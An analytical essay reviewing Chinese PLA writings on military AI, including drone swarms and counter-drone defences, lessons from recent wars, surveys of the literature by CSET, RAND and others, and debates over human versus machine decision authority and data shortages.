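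Xu and Yang point out in PLA Daily that cheap swarms and low casualties change the balance of losses and gains in war and greatly lower the threshold for starting one. An opponent may also mistake an unmanned vehicle on reconnaissance for the start of an attack, since the same vehicle can often both scout and strike.

### Defences that do not run out

The calculation changes if the base has a defence that does not use up missiles. Suppose jamming first disables half the drones, leaving 50. The base fires one missile at each and stops 40. If it has time to fire its last 10 missiles at the 10 survivors, it stops 8 more, and 2 drones get through instead of 52. The attacker would have to send 200 drones to get 52 through again. Lasers and high-power microwaves can keep firing as long as they have power, but their range is limited and a laser can target only one drone at a time, so a large enough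 swarm could still overwhelm them.

In PLA Daily of 21 July 2021, Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong compare unmanned and counter-unmanned operations to spear and shield, and write that every defence has gaps and no attack succeeds everywhere. In their account, the defender can use ordinary air defence, lasers, microwaves, jamming and swarms of his own, or attack the ships or aircraft that launch the drones. As an example of electronic deception, they cite Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone in December 2011. Iran says it deceived the drone, but American officials blamed a malfunction.

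They nevertheless think that cost favours the attacker. They put the price of a Predator drone at about 3 million dollars and that of an F-22 fighter at about 123 million, so one fighter costs as much as 41 drones. But a Predator cannot do an F-22's job, and the price of a fighter does not show how much it costs to stop a drone. Their better argument is that a defender who does not know where an attack will come from, or what it is aimed at, has to keep a whole system of sensors, interceptors and guns on alert. Even so, a navy will fire a missile that costs more than the drone if the drone would otherwise hit a ship.

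Missiles destroy drones one by one, but a jamming method that works against one drone probably works against all others of its type. Wang and Yan want common standards for data links and communication protocols so that vehicles from different services can work together. These standards would make a swarm more flexible, but they would also give the enemy a single target to study and break. Even if a swarm can lose any one vehicle and keep working, its shared software or radio link may still be a single point of failure.

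The attacker can respond to jamming by changing frequencies, as a headquarters network did automatically during an anti-jamming drill that PLA Daily described in July 2026. The attacker can also build drones that need no radio link after launch, so their orders can't be jammed, although this also means they can't be recalled. Effective jamming therefore encourages an army to leave more of the decision to the machine, as does the demand for a faster loop.

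### What PLA authors learn from recent wars

Yang and Gao's main example is the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Azerbaijan used reconnaissance drones, armed drones and drones that crash into their targets against Armenian air defences and ground troops. Armenia responded with its own drones, mobile counter-drone systems and shoulder-fired missiles. The war is good evidence that drones can badly damage an army whose air defences cannot cope with them, but weaker evidence for swarms, because people controlled most of these drones individually.

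An article of 8 July 2026 on the PLA Daily website cites two more wars. In Ukraine, large numbers of small drones, each steered by a pilot through an onboard camera, have hunted heavy armour, and in the Red Sea, drones have tied down ocean-going fleets. The article concludes that drones are no longer just scouts but an important combat force, which is hard to dispute. But the pilots in Ukraine each steer one drone at a time rather than a swarm, and the drones in the Red Sea tied fleets down without defeating them. These wars support the claims about numbers and cost much better than the claim that machines coordinating among themselves will win. Li Zuohu and Wang Kui cite only "recent military practice" without naming a war, so a reader cannot check whether their lesson fits the case.

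Yang and Gao, writing in PLA Daily, give an older example in which drones were essential but other weapons did most of the destruction. In the Bekaa Valley in 1982, Israel first worked out in detail where the Syrian air-defence sites were. Its drones then tricked the Syrians into switching on their radars, and missiles that home in on radar signals destroyed more than ten of the sites in a short time. Yang and Gao conclude that neither unmanned nor counter-unmanned forces can achieve the aims of a war alone, and that people and unmanned systems working together will remain the most effective combination for a long time.

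Li Jiyong reached a similar view in a 2020 PLA Daily article about the infantry. He argued that however far unmanned technology develops, a clash between two systems still comes down to people fighting people on the ground. The war between Azerbaijan and Armenia that autumn supported his argument in one respect. Azerbaijan's drones had worn down the Armenian army for weeks, but infantry took the hilltop town of Shusha, and Armenia accepted a ceasefire within days.

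## How far the authors agree

Many Chinese military authors share Li Jiyong's view that people still determine the outcome of wars, but a handful of articles can't show how many do. Since 2021, foreign researchers have surveyed large numbers of these writings at least four times, using a different sample each time.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan searched their six outlets for "intelligent warfare" and "military intelligentization" and found 52 articles, which they sorted by theme. Cooperation between people and machines appeared in 34 articles, data, algorithms or computing power in 31, and ethics in 11. Most authors expected people to stay in command, while a minority expected machines to eventually replace them.

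*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), written at Georgetown University's research centre CSET, reviews 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on the 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI. PLA staff wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the authors thought the United States was ahead. They worried about data, sensors, communications, cyber security, technical standards, testing and trust in the software, but still favoured building military AI.

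Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) at the RAND Corporation, another American research organization, reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals with PLA ties, along with officers' public statements and news reports. Their study, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, notes that much of the research they reviewed concerns the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. They found reports of units in several regions using AI to manage supplies, but only concepts in PLA publications for faster OODA loops and machines that coordinate among themselves. They add that in January 2026, after their sample ended, state television reported on swarm tests at the National University of Defense Technology, the PLA's engineering school, where one operator can control more than 200 drones.

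For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, reviewed all the articles on military theory that the newspaper PLA Daily printed in 2023. Of about 370 articles, 132 mentioned military AI, including 40 that discussed its use in decisions and 27 that discussed unmanned weapons. The authors wrote at length about machines getting out of control, biased data and accidental escalation, so Takagi thinks they know that the technology may disappoint them.

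Two studies reach nearly opposite conclusions about escalation, and their samples help explain why. Most of the scholars Bresnick cites feared that AI would make escalation harder to control, whereas Wang and colleagues found little attention to the subject. Bresnick searched for articles that pair AI with terms such as "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", and people who write about deterrence are likely to discuss stability. The RAND sample used by Wang and colleagues contains many engineering papers on subjects such as tracking ships and steering missiles, which are less likely to mention escalation. Neither result describes Chinese military opinion as a whole.

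### A new form of war?

Dahm (2020), in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, found several PLA authors who regard intelligentized warfare as highly developed informatized warfare. They still see it as a contest between whole systems of forces that depend on information moving through networks. Other authors had begun to treat it as a separate, later stage. Dahm also reads the Chinese text of the 2019 white paper as describing an evolution within informatized warfare. But the Chinese phrase (向信息化战争演变) ordinarily means "evolving toward informatized war", as in the official English version, so it does not settle whether intelligentized warfare is a separate stage.

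Two civilian scholars, Jia Zifang of China Foreign Affairs University and Wang Dong of Peking University, argue in detail against treating intelligentized warfare as a new form of war. Their 2020 paper, *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The influence of AI technology on the form of war and its strategic significance"), calls AI an "enabler" of informatized warfare and describes its effects at three levels. Individual weapons detect more and cost less, partly because an army can copy a trained program, while every fighter pilot needs about five years of training. Large numbers of cheap weapons can then form networks that survive the loss of any one member. The force as a whole completes its OODA loop faster.

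Jia and Wang Dong quote Engels, who wrote that technical advances force changes in the way armies fight, often against their commanders' will. But they consider AI a branch of information technology and do not rank it with gunpowder, machines or computers. In their view, it works through the hardware and software an informatized force already has, and they propose the label "informatized plus specialized intelligence".

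Jia and Wang Dong sharply criticize Yuan Yi, who argued in the newspaper Guangming Daily in May 2016 that AlphaGo had shown computers could imitate intuition and inspiration. They object that one spectacular case proves little, and that current AI suits tasks with clear rules and measurable goals. The first objection still holds, but the second is dated. By 2023, according to Takagi, writers in PLA Daily were discussing AI that had outscored 90 percent of candidates on the American bar exam, and expected language models to write entire operational plans. Yuan's conclusion was closer to Jia and Wang's than their tone suggests. He thought AI might push informatized warfare toward intelligentized warfare, while they think it pushes informatized warfare toward a version "based on intelligent units".

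Li Shijiang's group at NDU took the other side in 2018, when it defined intelligentized warfare as a form of warfare in its own right. Some authors in Takagi's sample agree. One recalls that manure from 300,000 horses once piled up in London's streets, a problem that seemed insoluble until cars replaced horses. The same author suggests that many problems of conventional war may disappear in the same way. Perhaps they will, but the analogy leaves out an enemy who would look for ways to defeat the new technology.

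Wang Ke and his co-authors proposed in 2019 that a new form of war has arrived only when equipment, organization and ways of operating have all changed. Jia and Wang Dong predict all three changes, so their denial of a new form of war is partly a disagreement over definitions. The substantive disagreement is about how far organization will change. Jia and Wang Dong expect networks without a centre in battles and campaigns, but they expect the force as a whole to still depend on headquarters, bases, airfields and radar stations that an enemy can destroy. An army could test that prediction in exercises.

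Whether intelligentized warfare counts as a new form of war still matters to a country that believes it is behind. If AI only improves informatized forces, the army with the best networks today will probably keep its lead. If AI brings a new form of war, a latecomer has a better chance of passing the leader. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, had this in mind when he called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors (quoted in Bresnick). PLA authors therefore have a motive to believe in a new form of war, which is a reason to demand stronger evidence from them.

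### Who decides, people or machines

Nearly everyone recommends that people and machines decide together, but this can mean very different arrangements. Zhou Guohui, Liu Wenshu and Zhang Jian describe three in an article on the military website of the newspaper Global Times. Software can search large amounts of data for patterns that help a commander decide. It can also generate plans and pick the best, or test a plan in simulation before anyone acts on it. They predict that decisions based on complete data will replace those based on intuition and experience, though they want human thought and machine calculation to complement each other.

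The doctrine that people decide wars comes from Marx and Mao. In the articles Pollpeter and Kerrigan read, authors defend it on three grounds: people design and manage the machines, war is ultimately about influencing a human enemy, and machines lack human creativity. None of these grounds requires a person to approve each attack, so an army could accept the doctrine on these grounds and still let its weapons choose their own targets. Fu Wanjuan, Yang Wenzhe and Xu Chunlei, for example, call people the decisive factor, but in their account people influence the weapons through software, data and the choice of goals, and AI then accomplishes the mission.

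The authors mostly agree that people should make the strategic decisions about when to start fighting, what the plans are and when to stop. They differ about the lower levels. Dong Wei and Gao Kai would have people assign missions and targets and define success, then let the weapons scout, strike and assess the damage on their own. Li Xu wants commanders at every level to make the decisions and issue the orders personally, and calls total autonomy for machines a disaster for the human race.

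The "majority" and the "minority" are not separate groups of officers, since Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite some of the same articles for both views. They cite Li Minghai's January 2019 article for the prediction that AI will take people "out of the loop" and that people will one day assist machines, but also include it among the articles that describe human creativity as irreplaceable. Chai Shan's June 2019 article is also in both groups. The two positions are compatible if people are irreplaceable now and machines take over later, or if each claim applies to a different level of command.

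Officers in combat units have reasons to want more automation. Gao and Chen serve in an air-defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan. In 2025 they described a system that receives a list of targets, compares the available weapons and assigns the strikes by itself. According to Wang and colleagues, they wrote of "autonomously closing the kill chain". A PLA Daily reporter watched a similar demonstration in July 2026, in which a commander still chose from the system's suggestions. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that AI cannot take responsibility for actions, so its users must understand its limits and establish who is accountable.

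An article on command skill in PLA Daily of 3 December 2026 divides the work between algorithms and people along similar lines. In its account, algorithms are better at fast calculation and at finding patterns in large amounts of information, while people understand complex situations, judge values and bear final responsibility. The claim about complex situations depends on how good the software is, and one author in Takagi's sample already expected AI to surpass most commanders. The claim about responsibility would hold however much the software improved, but that responsibility protects human control only if commanders have time to judge the cases they answer for.

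### Can the PLA do it?

None of these researchers reports a Chinese author who wants the PLA to give up on AI, but the authors disagree about how serious the obstacles are. General Liu stressed the opportunity, and Major General Zeng Haiqing of the Henan Provincial Military District writes of combat systems that can "see, understand, learn, and think". Specialists who work with the technology tend to be less confident. A paper from a laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing described Chinese military AI as still in its infancy, a judgment Bresnick considers perhaps too harsh.

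Data is the most persistent complaint. In 2019 AMS staff called for common formats and better checks on whether military data is authentic. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy later wrote that the PLA still keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitizes it, which introduces errors and prevents other units from training their own systems on it. Exercises provide some data, but they lack the scale and intensity of combat. Even real combat would not solve the problem at once, because someone has to label the data, and the accuracy of the labels depends on how well that person knows what happened. If an observer mistakes a decoy for a destroyed launcher, the model will be trained on that error.

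Authors propose several remedies for the shortage of military data, including simulated data, help from commercial firms and methods that learn from small samples. One such method, transfer learning, starts with a model trained on a related problem and adjusts it with the few military examples available. It works only to the extent that the two problems are similar, so a program trained to recognize merchant ships may still fail to recognize a camouflaged warship.

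Testing poses a similar difficulty. The scholars Bresnick cites point out that no army can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it may face, and that tests are expensive and can cause accidents. A drone that passes alone must also pass in a swarm, where the communications and data processing it relies on may fail. According to these scholars, the PLA lacks adequate standards for such tests, and soldiers who cannot tell why a program recommends something may not use it. Other soldiers may trust it too much. Authors in the RAND sample warn of "information cocoons", in which officers overlook every explanation the software does not offer them.

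By late 2026, warnings about uncertainty had become part of the newspaper debate. Li Minghai wrote in 2019 that good algorithms would clear the fog of war. An article in PLA Daily of 5 November 2026 argues that, although AI has made the battlefield much more transparent, uncertainty is now hidden in every link of the chain of command.

The machines also lagged behind the theory for years. A contributor to PLA Daily wrote on 20 April 2023 that unmanned platforms still had little intelligence or autonomy and did not suit a fast, hard-fought battle. Developers had built them separately from crewed vehicles, so the two often did not match in technical standards or performance. The 200-drone tests suggest progress since then, although flying in precise formation during a test is easier than coordinating under jamming and fire.

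Zhang Xicheng is more concerned with people's habits than with equipment. In PLA Daily of 25 November 2026, he criticizes units that still plan from old experience and use intelligent platforms with the thinking of mechanized war. He adds that technology will not become fighting power if it stays in laboratories and on display stands, and he wants units to practise with it against a real opponent. He names no units and gives no figures, so his article shows that he sees a problem but not how common it is.

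The PLA has long worried about its officers, and uses the phrase "five incapables" for those who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. AI might help such officers, but Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no article that proposed using it for this purpose. In the articles that Wang and colleagues read, the authors want to train the officers instead, with standard courses and a library of practice cases. One group suggests sending personnel to work on large civilian projects that use AI. Training matters even if the software is good, because an officer who cannot judge a situation will also struggle to judge a program's account of it.

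It is harder to say how widespread these doubts are. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick counted recommendations and general remarks about China's shortcomings as evidence of what authors thought the PLA lacked. That is reasonable, but researchers everywhere recommend more work in their own field, so the method probably counts some doubts that the authors did not have. Also, only 59 of the 130 articles were on obstacles.

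### NDU and the other institutions

No one has shown that NDU authors think differently from the rest. AMS authors wrote more than a quarter of the articles in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample, but they do not compare opinions by institution. Bresnick's list of the seven most frequent affiliations has NUDT first, with 14, and does not include NDU. Wang and colleagues mention an author from NDU's Joint Operations College who wants AI to combine information from many domains, but officers of the Eastern Theater Command's air-defence brigade want much the same.

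The institutions seem to favour different subjects, which fits their jobs. NDU's Li Minghai and Li Shijiang write about command and the shape of future war, AMS staff produced the series on data, and NUDT researchers often write about algorithms and unmanned systems. But even within NDU, Li Shijiang's group and the university's 2020 strategy textbook differ over whether intelligentized warfare is a form of war in its own right.

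A fair comparison of NDU and AMS would need articles on the same question, from the same years and outlets, that name each author's unit, a detail PLA Daily often omits. It would also need many more articles. Suppose eight of 13 NDU articles predicted a new form of war, but only five of 13 AMS articles did. If the institutions did not differ, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 43 percent of the time.

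### What agreement is worth

Agreement is strong evidence when people reach the same conclusion independently. Suppose each author is right about a yes-or-no question 60 percent of the time, and both answers seem equally likely at first. If ten authors independently reach the same answer, the odds that they are right are about 58 to 1. If all ten took their answer from one report that is also right 60 percent of the time, the odds are only 3 to 2.

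PLA authors are less independent of one another than their number suggests. Each "Military Forum" page in PLA Daily has one responsible editor. Xu Sanfei had that role on 18 May 2021 (PLA Daily 2021) and Hou Yongbo on 20 April 2023. Xu's page ran under a series title that urges readers to study military affairs, study war and study fighting. Authors repeat the leadership's phrases, and many draw on the same foreign material, such as AlphaGo, Boyd's loop and American weapons programmes. Dahm suspects that one of their concepts, a highly mobile autonomous force that strikes across domains, comes from the US Army. Jia and Wang Dong, who argue that AI has not created a new form of war, also rely heavily on American military experiments.

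An author also cannot easily deny in an official newspaper that people decide wars or that the PLA should pursue intelligentization. When everyone affirms these points, a reader learns what the Party expects but little about what officers believe. In an earlier study, CSET researchers similarly called high-level plans poor indicators of AI development in practice and turned to what officers and engineers write.

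Criticism can also be formulaic, since "some units" is a stock phrase in the Party press and leaders often invite complaints about slow reform. The complaint about data deserves more weight because it has appeared over seven years in technical papers, newspaper columns and writing by AMS staff and naval academics, in publications with different readers. Some of these authors also describe specific faults, such as records kept on paper, that they could hardly have copied from an American report or a leader's speech.
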